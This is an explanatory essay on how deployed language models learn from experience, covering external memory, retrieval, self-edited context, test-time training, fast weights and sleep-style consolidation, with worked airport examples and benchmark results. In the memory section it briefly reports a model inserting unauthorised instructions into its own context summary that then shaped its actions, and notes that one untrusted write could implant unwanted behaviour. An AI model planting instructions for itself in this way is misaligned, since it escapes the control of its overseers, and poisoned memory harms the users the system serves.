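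When a model answers wrongly, it may never have represented the knife as being in the bag, or it may have represented this but failed to use it. Test scores can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could by probing for the knife's location and then causally intervening on that representation. The second explanation is plausible because the Othello models seemed to use only part of the board they encoded when they learned a new task. GPT-5.1 similarly failed to follow rules it had just listed, though the information there was written out.

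### Games without instructions

Most CL-bench tasks provide written rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, gives the player no instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score as of 24 July 2026, at 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Of the 25 public demonstration games, the model completed five that no model had beaten before.

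The same model scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the two earlier versions of the test, where it sees examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another and has to infer the rule. So inferring an unfamiliar rule from well-chosen examples is not its main obstacle. In the interactive version, it also has to choose actions that reveal the rules and remember what it has tried, so a low score could come from either poor exploration or a failure to learn from the results.

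More recent models have started to improve with practice. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, a model plays ten times. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to get substantially better over the ten games. The title's comparison with humans applies only to this game. The game is on sale, so the models may have read about it in training, but they had that knowledge from the first game, so it can't easily explain why they played better in later ones.

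## How is external memory added to a language model?

A model with fixed weights can improve from its first game to its tenth only if its context includes some record of the earlier games. Over months of use, that record becomes too long for any context window. Other software then has to store it outside the model and add the useful parts to the context when they are needed.

An external memory system writes information down, stores it, and brings it back into the model's context. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) expresses these steps in symbols. The system first turns a history of conversations $H$ into a stored memory $M = I(H)$. When a question $q$ arrives, it retrieves some items $C = R(q, M)$, and the model produces an answer $\hat{y} = G(q, C)$.

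Suppose a user tells a travel assistant in March that they always fly from Leeds. In May the assistant suggests a flight from Leeds, and the user replies, "No, I've moved to Bristol. Use that from now on." In July the user starts a new conversation with "Find me a flight to Lisbon." The request doesn't mention a departure airport, so the assistant will search from Bristol only if the correction from May is added to its context.

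### Retrieval-augmented generation

The simplest kind of memory keeps the old text as it is and searches it. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced this method in 2020, for answering questions from Wikipedia, and called it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It works the same way on a company's manuals or a user's old messages:

1. Software splits the text into passages, often of a few hundred tokens.
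2. A separate network, the embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. When a request arrives, the embedding model turns it into a list too, and the software ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to that one.
4. The software inserts the top few passages into the context.
5. The language model answers.

Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. For this example, three invented numbers will do, standing for air travel, Lisbon and moving house. The July request has the list (0.8, 0.6, 0). Multiplying it by a passage's list entry by entry, and adding up the results, gives the passage's score:

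| Passage | List | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March: "I always fly from Leeds." | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| April: "The food in Lisbon was wonderful." | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| May: "No, I've moved to Bristol. Use that from now on." | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |

The correction ranks last because it is mostly about moving house. If the software inserts only two passages, the model receives an outdated message and a remark about food, so it will probably look for flights from Leeds.

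Inserting all three may not be enough either. In one version of the 2020 system, the model read each passage separately and then averaged the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is an answer and $z$ is a passage. The weights $p(z \mid x)$ are computed from the scores with the same exponential formula that produces token probabilities, which gives 0.393, 0.322 and 0.285. Suppose the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 after the March message and 0 after the May one, "Bristol" the reverse, and each answer 0.1 after the remark about food. The weighted total is then 0.39 for "Leeds" and 0.29 for "Bristol". The outdated answer gets the higher total because the March message resembles the request more closely than the May one does, and the model never processes the two messages together.

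Most current systems put all the retrieved passages into one context, where attention can relate them to each other. The model may then detect that a message from May corrects one from March, especially if the passages are dated.

### Notes that a model writes for itself

Other systems use a language model to condense each conversation. The model might update a store of facts, replacing "home airport: Leeds" with "home airport: Bristol", or rewrite a summary of information about the user after every session. Either way, the system resolves the conflict in May, soon after the correction, rather than in July.

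Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested how much this matters. In their tasks, a customer might agree on a refund in one session, change the amount in another, and ask for the refund in a third without repeating the amount. Software checked that the agent couldn't find the amount anywhere except in its memory. The table gives the range of success rates for GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 across three areas of work:

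| Memory | Success when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0–5% |
| Retrieval by embedding | 30–95% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80–100% |
| Store of facts that overwrites old values | 70–100% |
| Full transcripts of all earlier sessions | 100% |

Retrieval returned old and new values together, and whether the agent picked the right one depended heavily on the model. In an earlier run with GPT-4.1 mini, combining retrieval with the fact store did worse than the fact store alone, because retrieval brought back values that the store had already replaced. These models date from 2025, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same weakness on customer-support tasks, scoring 75% with retrieval and 100% with either the summary or the fact store.

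A model can also store procedures. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) describes two systems that do this for agents that use websites. Agent Workflow Memory writes a reusable series of steps after each success and puts all these workflows into the context for later tasks. ReasoningBank writes more general lessons from both failures and successes, and retrieves only those that seem relevant. After the conversation in May, such a system might write "Before booking travel, check whether the user has moved", which could help with other users too.

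### Editing the context

In the systems above, the harness decides when to save and retrieve information. MemGPT, from 2023, gave the model more control by letting it move information in and out of its context. The design borrowed from operating systems, which move data between a small, fast working memory and a large disk.

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, go further and let the model rewrite its context freely. An ordinary language model can only add to the context $c_t$ that it has at step $t$:

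$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f(c_t)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means appending the new text to the old. A context language model produces the entire next context, $c_{t+1} = f(c_t)$. In practice, the context is a file, and the model edits it with the same commands it would use on any other file. One model directing a group of other agents maintained a table of their progress and edited it 163 times, which kept its context between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

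This works with existing models. With a context limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B answered 59.4% of the questions on a test of difficult web research, about a tenth more than with the best alternative, which summarises the context when it gets long. It also used about a fifth less computation. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) reports a larger effect for GPT 6.1 with the same token limit. The model scored 56% on a test of document research when it decided what to condense and 21% when the harness decided. Models differed widely in how well they managed their own context.

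Managing a context is partly a skill that training puts into the weights. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did worse on the web research test when it edited its own context (28.8%) than with automatic summaries (34.7%). After reinforcement learning with each method, it scored about the same with self-editing (42.5%) as with summaries (42.1%).

Changing text in the middle of the context normally forces the model to recompute the cached keys and values for everything after it, because they depend on the earlier text. Shao and colleagues save about a third of the computation on the server by keeping the old cache entries for text that the edit left alone. Those entries still carry traces of whatever the model deleted. Shao and colleagues suggest that this can help, since it preserves information from the past. It could also mean that deleting a false statement from the file doesn't fully remove its influence.

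### How the correction can get lost

Summarizing a message for storage requires guessing which details will matter later. Suppose a user mentions having moved, and the system records only "home airport: Bristol". That note will help the system find the right flight later, but it may be no use when the user asks for a train to Edinburgh, because it leaves out the move, which also affects trains, restaurants and the weather forecast.

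He and colleagues measured such losses by tracing facts from the original conversations into the stored memories. Memory-R2 kept 72.6% of them intact, and MemoryOS kept 98.4%. Yet MemoryOS answered fewer questions correctly than plain RAG did, so keeping a fact isn't enough. Memory systems often scatter related facts across several notes, mix them with unrelated ones, or reword them so that they resemble a later question less closely than the original message did.

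Rewriting a memory repeatedly makes the losses worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2026). In an experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model could solve 33 tasks without any memory. With a memory that a model had condensed from past attempts, it solved only 22 of them after one pass through the material and 20 after ten. The summaries in Mishra and Mishra's study did much better, but they covered only a handful of sessions, and the results depended heavily on how the summary was made. When the "summary" simply cut off older text, success on changed facts was between 0% and 15%.

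Even a correct note that reaches the context may have no effect. In Mishra and Mishra's tests of retrieval with GPT-4.1 mini, the latest value was in the context in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number is probably a little higher than 30, because their software sometimes missed a value that the agent had written in a different format. The agent's failure to act on a value in its context resembles GPT-5.1's failure to follow rules it had just listed for itself.

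A note can also conflict with what the model learned in training. This can easily happen when a company defines a common term in an unusual way, but it is unlikely with a person's home airport, which isn't in the training data. As with flipped labels, a large model may then follow the note with less confidence. Benchmarks for personal memory hardly test this, since most of their questions are about individual users.

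False notes may do the most damage, because the system can reuse them indefinitely. Ye and colleagues found that the model writing lessons for web agents kept recommending an API, a channel through which programs exchange data directly. Nobody had told the model that the agents had only a browser and could not use an API. Shao and colleagues cite a more worrying case from OpenAI, in which a model put unauthorised instructions into a summary of its own context and those instructions affected what it did next.

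### Scores on long-term memory

LongMemEval is one of the most widely used tests of memory for conversations. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), it has 500 questions, some of which depend on facts that the user later changed and some of which the model should decline because the user never gave the answer. He and colleagues ran it together with PersonaMem-v2, which tests whether a model picks up preferences that users reveal indirectly, and MINT-Eval, which requires combining several pieces of information that are easy to confuse. These are their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with low reasoning effort:

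| What the model receives | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6% | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| The whole history | 84.0% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Passages from two rounds of RAG | 90.0% | 48.4% | 34.5% |
| Output of the best of eleven memory systems | 84.0% | 45.9% | 38.4% |
| Only the passages with the evidence | 92.8% | 69.7% | – |

Plain retrieval (RAG) beat every memory system on the first two tests. On MINT-Eval, two memory systems beat it, but neither did as well as giving the model the whole history. These differences are uncertain because the team ran only a sample of each test with this model, and a six-point lead on LongMemEval is about six questions. On all 500 questions, with Qwen3.6-27B, RAG scored 81.4% and the best memory system 79.4%. Without the second round of retrieval, RAG scored 82.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna, slightly below the best memory systems.

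LongMemEval suits retrieval well, since many of its answers appear almost word for word in a single old message. Memory systems help more when the answer depends on many messages. He et al. also found that memory systems can make up their losses simply by searching the original conversations as well as the notes. This raised one system, SimpleMem, from 73.6% to 82.8% on LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B, just above plain RAG.

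### When memory amounts to learning

Examples in a prompt fail the strictest definition of learning, which requires a lasting change, because their effect ends with the context. A model with external memory can meet that requirement because its stored files last, provided that we count the model, software and files together as the learner. But a lasting change isn't enough to show learning, since writing in a notebook or adding an entry to LOOK-UP's table also produces one. Researchers also need to show that the system's experience makes it better at later tasks, preferably including tasks unlike those it has stored.

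Continual Learning Bench, which researchers at UC Berkeley, Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison built, runs the same system on the same tasks twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it doesn't use. If $r_{\text{with}}$ and $r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards in the two conditions and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the normalised gain is

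$$\hat{g} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose an agent needs nine queries per question when it starts afresh and three when it can use its experience. Its rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, and with a maximum of 1 the gain is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. A strong model that does well both times has no gain, however high its score. These are some of the actual results, averaged over all six sequences:

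| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
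| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Comparing systems at equal cost matters because a memory system might do better simply by using more computation. GPT-5.4 gained nearly the same amount with Mem0 as with its plain history, at nearly the same cost, so there is no sign that Mem0 helped it learn more. Zhang and colleagues designed ACE, the system from *Agentic Context Engineering*, to prevent the loss of detail, but it cost the most and gained little. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends another comparison, with retrieval from a fixed collection of documents, to check that the benefit comes from adding new experience.

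Short tests may unfairly favor plain history. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench have at most a few dozen tasks, apart from one with 90. If each task adds 2,000 tokens, the tenth task comes with 18,000 tokens of history and the 500th with nearly a million. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) therefore argues that results from short runs don't show which method is best over a long one. For Mishra and Mishra's tasks, full transcripts were already poor value, since the best alternative in each area gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as many extra successes per extra dollar. The cost of rereading old text is also a reason to store memory in the weights, although *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that text is easier to inspect and correct.

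A long shared history can also mix up lessons from different kinds of task. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.04 from a single history of everything it had done, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse than when it started afresh. When the software matched each task with experience of the same kind, the models gained 0.31 and 0.19 respectively. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) similarly found that a single rule helped on the type of task it came from but hurt performance when the system applied it to every task.

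Whether experience helps can depend on the order of tasks. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites, Ye and colleagues found that the memory system ReasoningBank raised GPT-5 mini's success rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. WebArena's usual order tends to run from easy to hard. When the team shuffled the tasks, the same memory system lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. An agent that gets hard tasks early has more chances to write a wrong lesson and then follow it. Giving the model that wrote the lessons more information about the tasks and the browser recovered only 31% of the loss.

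Other results are more encouraging. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every model did better with each memory setup than with no memory. However, specialized memory systems didn't reliably beat the simpler notes that came with the harness. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes Hippocam, a system whose accuracy kept rising over 300 tasks in one stream of medical diagnosis tasks. In the second half of that stream and of another, it was more accurate than two rival systems and cost about 10% less per task. The evidence suggests that models with external memory can improve with experience, though unevenly.

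Continual Learning Bench tests whether the improvement carries over to new cases by changing the situation partway through a sequence of tasks, for example by renaming the tables in the database. The gain on the first task after a change measures how much the old experience still helps before the system gets new feedback. For GPT-5.4 with its plain history, this part of the gain was close to zero, so nearly all its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most, although it gained less overall than it did with plain history. Writing notes may make a model separate what is generally true of a database from what happened on one question, though the benchmark didn't test that explanation.

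By the same reasoning, the travel assistant that finds a flight from Bristol in July has shown only that it can retrieve a fact. If it also offers a train from Bristol and asks whether the user's dentist is still in Leeds, it has used the correction to draw conclusions that nobody stored.

### Does retrieval make a system more knowing?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard retrieval and external memory as attempts to compensate for what language models lack. They think these additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing", because they add support for an answer but no process that evaluates it.

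Retrieval raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score on LongMemEval, which grades answers on whether they are correct rather than convincing, from 17.6% to 90.0%. On an ability-based account of knowledge, a system that can answer about five times as many questions about a user knows more about that user.

But they are right that the retrieval step doesn't evaluate what it finds. The score of 0.80 for "I always fly from Leeds" measures how closely the message matches the subject of the request, and it would be the same if the message were outdated, mistaken or a joke. The model has to evaluate the passages when it reads them, and the wide spread of results on changed facts shows that models often fail to do so. A citation can hide this failure because it makes the answer look as though somebody has checked it.

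Models sometimes evaluate the information in their memory. Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full transcripts of earlier sessions in their customer-support tasks, and it completed only 75% of the refunds that depended on them, while the three older models completed all of theirs. In the failed cases, it found and quoted the right amounts but declined to pay because the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", and it asked for a supervisor to confirm. This was sensible, since the customer might have invented the new amount. The benchmark counted it as a failure, so training a model to score well on such tests would train it not to ask for confirmation.

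## Can a deployed model learn by changing its weights?

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares deployed language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. A model has the knowledge that training put into its weights and whatever is in its context, but nothing passes from the context into the weights.

If learning requires a lasting change in the learner, a model with fixed weights seems unable to learn while people use it. The usual reply is that activations and stored text can also hold what a model has learned.

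### Which changes count

Activations don't outlast the context. But a person who applies a new rule ten seconds after hearing it is probably also relying on brain activity that will soon fade, and we still say that they learned the rule.

Stored text does last. Deleting the travel assistant's notes would erase its information about the user, but restoring a model's old weights would also erase what later training had added. A more serious objection is that someone who has to look everything up hasn't absorbed it. If that is right, a model should be able to do more with a fact in its weights than with the same fact in its context.

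### The same facts in the context and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The model either got a set of invented facts in its context or was fine-tuned on them, meaning trained a little further. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always came before the description. The test then gave the model the description and asked it to pick the right name from four.

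With the facts in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning had taught the model which names tend to come after a description, and it always chose those names, whatever the question, instead of using the facts.

The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It was large again for syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model did much better on these when the statements were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories, perhaps because it could also infer the answer from related facts. Neither method did well when the only fact about a category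 was which larger category it belonged to.

The team then combined the two methods. They gave a model the facts in context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset matched in-context learning and often scored higher. So weights can store a conclusion, but in these experiments a model had to draw it in context first.

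The experiments used only one model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others. For the largest datasets, the team put only an eighth of the documents in the context because longer contexts caused interference. Still, the results count against the idea that a model has absorbed a fact only when it is in the weights, because the model could do less with fine-tuned facts than with facts in context, even though the fine-tuned facts lasted longer.

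### Weights that change as the model reads

Some models contain a matrix that works partly like a context and partly like a set of weights. Its entries, which change as the model reads, are called fast weights to distinguish them from the slow weights learned during training. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models in which the fast weights adapt to each sequence while the slow weights stay fixed.

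The matrix $S$ is an associative memory, which stores a value $v$ under a key $k$. A common way to update it is the delta rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta\, k k^{T}) + \beta\, v k^{T}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the memory changes. The first term erases what $S$ held under the key, and the second writes the new value. The model reads from the memory by computing $Sk$.

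Suppose "home airport" has the key (0.6, 0.8), Leeds is the value (1, 0) and Bristol is (0, 1). Start from an empty memory, with $\beta = 1$. Writing "Leeds" gives

$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Reading with the same key gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 in the first place and 0 in the second, which is Leeds. When the user moves, writing "Bristol" under the key removes the old entry:

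$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

A read now returns (0, 1), or Bristol. Without the erasing term it would return (1, 1), a mixture of both cities.

Trouble starts when two keys overlap. Suppose "office" has the key (1, 0), and the user's office is in Leeds. Writing this produces

$$S_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The office is stored correctly, but a read for the home airport now returns (0.6, 0.64), almost a tie between Leeds and Bristol. Storing the second fact damaged the first, even though nobody said anything new about the airport, because both are stored in the same few numbers.

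The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. If the error is half the squared distance between $Sk$ and $v$, one step of size $\beta$ gives exactly this update. So a model with this kind of memory runs a learning algorithm on its context, whereas for ordinary transformers this is only a hypothesis.

Titans, a Google design, uses a small network as its memory instead of a single matrix, and changes it more when the input is surprising. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) counts Titans among the methods that update parameters during deployment. But Titans's memory, like $S$, lasts only for a session, so one could equally call its parameters activations. An argument based on whether the "weights" change therefore depends partly on what engineers call weights.

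With Nested Learning, whether a deployed model learns by changing its weights is a matter of degree. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every token but keeps nothing after the context ends, while the feed-forward networks never change after training. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and their co-authors add a chain of networks that update at different rates. One might change every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, so the slower network still holds older material after the faster one has overwritten it. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents the approach as a way to reduce or avoid the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones.

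### Training on the current input

Test-time training uses the current input as training data. ARC puzzles suit it well because each puzzle comes with a few solved examples. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes how one system does this:

1. It makes altered versions of the puzzle's examples.
2. It trains the model on them for a short time.
3. The adapted model predicts answers for the test grid.
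4. The system combines the predictions and chooses the most promising by vote.

The system adapts to each puzzle independently. In a small test, Llama-3.2-1B solved none of eight held-out puzzles when given examples in the prompt, and test-time training had a 10% success rate. The researchers had already excluded puzzles that seemed unsolvable for the model.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) applied the idea to long documents. The model read 128 tokens at a time, with only the previous 2,048 in view. After it predicted each chunk, one gradient step changed some of the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of its layers. The weights were reset to their original values before the next document.

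This lowered prediction error by 5% to 8% in three ordinary transformers and took 34% to 49% more time. For Qwen3-1.7B, the updates helped more than seeing the whole document did. Its average error on 20 books was 3.093 with the short window alone, 3.091 with all 32,000 tokens in view, and 2.922 with the short window and updates.

But the updated weights didn't retain the content. Saka hid most of a document from Qwen3-4B and asked questions about it:

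| Test | Whole document in view | Only the last 2,048 tokens | Last 2,048 tokens, after updating on the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 39% | 11% | 12% |

Saka concludes that the weights had adapted to the document's style and vocabulary, which helps the model predict the next word but not find a fact.

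The results seem to depend on what the updates store. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) train the fast weights to match the model's own activations at the next position rather than to predict the next token directly. This raised RULER scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four released models. Their result doesn't contradict Saka's, because they measured improvement over the original model, not whether the weights could replace text the model could no longer see.

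Saka also tried to store individual facts by training on each one 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B then answered 78% of rephrased questions in the plain question-and-answer format used in training, but only 30% in a chat format. With the fact in the prompt, it answered 80% of the chat questions. Storing 30 facts in the smaller Qwen3-4B cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of that drop came from answers that lacked the expected marker, but the score still fell from 86% to 72% under lenient grading.

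Training on a rule's consequences worked much better than training on its wording. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to learn a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. After repeated training on a statement of the rule, the model could recite the rule perfectly but classified new cases no better than chance.

Saka next had the model classify cases with the rule in its prompt, and trained it to give the same answers without the prompt. It then scored 0.83 on new cases, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in the prompt (chance is 0.5). A similar update changed its GSM8K score by only 1 to 1.5 points. The comparison with the fact-writing experiment is not quite fair, because that experiment stored 30 facts in a smaller model rather than one rule. But the difference between reciting the rule and applying it is clear, and it agrees with what Lampinen and colleagues found about adding inferences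 to the training data.

### Adding knowledge without losing the old

The damage to Qwen3-4B's maths is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys earlier abilities. As with the airport and the office, but on a much larger scale, the training changes weights that the old abilities also use.

One precaution is to freeze the original weights and put the new knowledge in an added module. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 16 contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. But the module affects every input, so it can still interfere with old abilities.

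Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, confine the changes much more tightly. They replace one feed-forward network with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. When new text arrives, they find the slots that it uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses, and train only those. The score for slot $i$ is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{b_i + 1}$$

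The first part is the slot's share of all slot uses in the new text. $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $b_i$ is the number that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that every batch uses scores zero however often the new text uses it, because log(1001/1001) = 0. For a slot that only nine batches use, the logarithm is log(1001/10), or about 4.6.

The team taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, training at most 500 slots at a time. They then measured how far its score had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge:

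| What they trained | Fall in score on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A LoRA module | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the others did, but the test measured only recall of those facts, not whether the model could reverse them or draw conclusions from them. The method also needs a model with a memory table. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such tables to already trained models and again finds little forgetting, whereas training all the weights severely damaged performance on GSM8K.

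Huang and colleagues classify such methods by when the model acquires the new memory. A company might train a module on its manuals before releasing an assistant, which makes the knowledge lasting but fixed. Or a second network might read a document a user has just uploaded and produce a LoRA module for it in one pass. This counts as learning during deployment, even though the second network was trained beforehand.

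In their survey, memories created before deployment take a lot of resources and nearly always persist, while those created during deployment take fewer but nearly always last only for a request or a session. Most of the methods used during deployment therefore don't meet the requirement for lasting change during use, even though they change weights or something like them. Lin and colleagues' method is an exception, because its changes stay until later training overwrites them. The survey lists it as short-lived, so its categories are rough.

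### Consolidation during "sleep"

Google's sleep framework tries to turn short-lived memories into lasting ones. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, build it on the networks with different update rates from Nested Learning. Before a fast network overwrites its contents, the model stops taking input and goes through a consolidation phase:

1. The software calculates the fast network's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
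2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower network.
3. It trains only these new weights, using text that the model generates, until the model with the update behaves like the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears the small sets of weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast network.

In a second phase, called "dreaming", the model writes training texts about the new material, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each promising text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for writing the texts that improved its copies. This extends SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data.

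One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about passages that were no longer in its context:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped, and most of the improvement came from texts the model wrote for itself. The gain over SEAL was only two to three points. On the eight ARC puzzles, sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, a difference of less than one puzzle.

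The evidence on forgetting comes from translation tests in two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, that the model hadn't seen in pretraining. When the model learned one after the other, most of the translation gains from in-context learning disappeared. A version with three consolidation stages translated almost as well as it did when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages.

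Sleep takes a lot of compute because dreaming trains a copy of the model for every text it tries. Consolidation also uses up capacity. The researchers suggest reserving extra weights in advance and activating them as needed. But the slowest network has no slower one to pass its memories to, so a model that kept learning for years might run out of capacity.

*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a different kind of sleep, proposed by Lee and others. Before clearing its cache, the model makes extra passes over its recent context to turn it into fast weights. Longer sleep helped the model use the cleared text on artificial tasks, but the results did not show whether the method would help models trained on ordinary web text.

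### Which methods are in use

Huang and colleagues report that most deployed systems still give a model new information as text in its context. Fast weights are also in use, at least in open models. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, three of every four layers have a memory updated by a version of the delta rule. Saka's gradient steps lowered these models' prediction error by less than 1%, perhaps because the models were already making a similar adjustment, though that adjustment is lost when the sequence ends.

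As far as is publicly known, Titans, Nested Learning, sparse memory fine-tuning and Google's sleep framework remain research. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which announced the framework in October 2026, still described deployed models as "largely static". Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also uses the word "dreaming", but for a process that organises Claude's stored memories and corrects mistakes in them, which changes external memory rather than the weights.

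Developers have practical reasons to keep new knowledge out of the weights. They can test a memory module before release, but not one that forms during a conversation. Huang and colleagues warn that a single write from an untrusted source could implant unwanted behaviour, and that later attempts to remove it may leave traces. If a user asks the travel assistant to forget where they live, a developer can delete the address from a file if it is stored there. Once training has spread the address across thousands of weights, removing it, or even checking that it has gone, is much harder.
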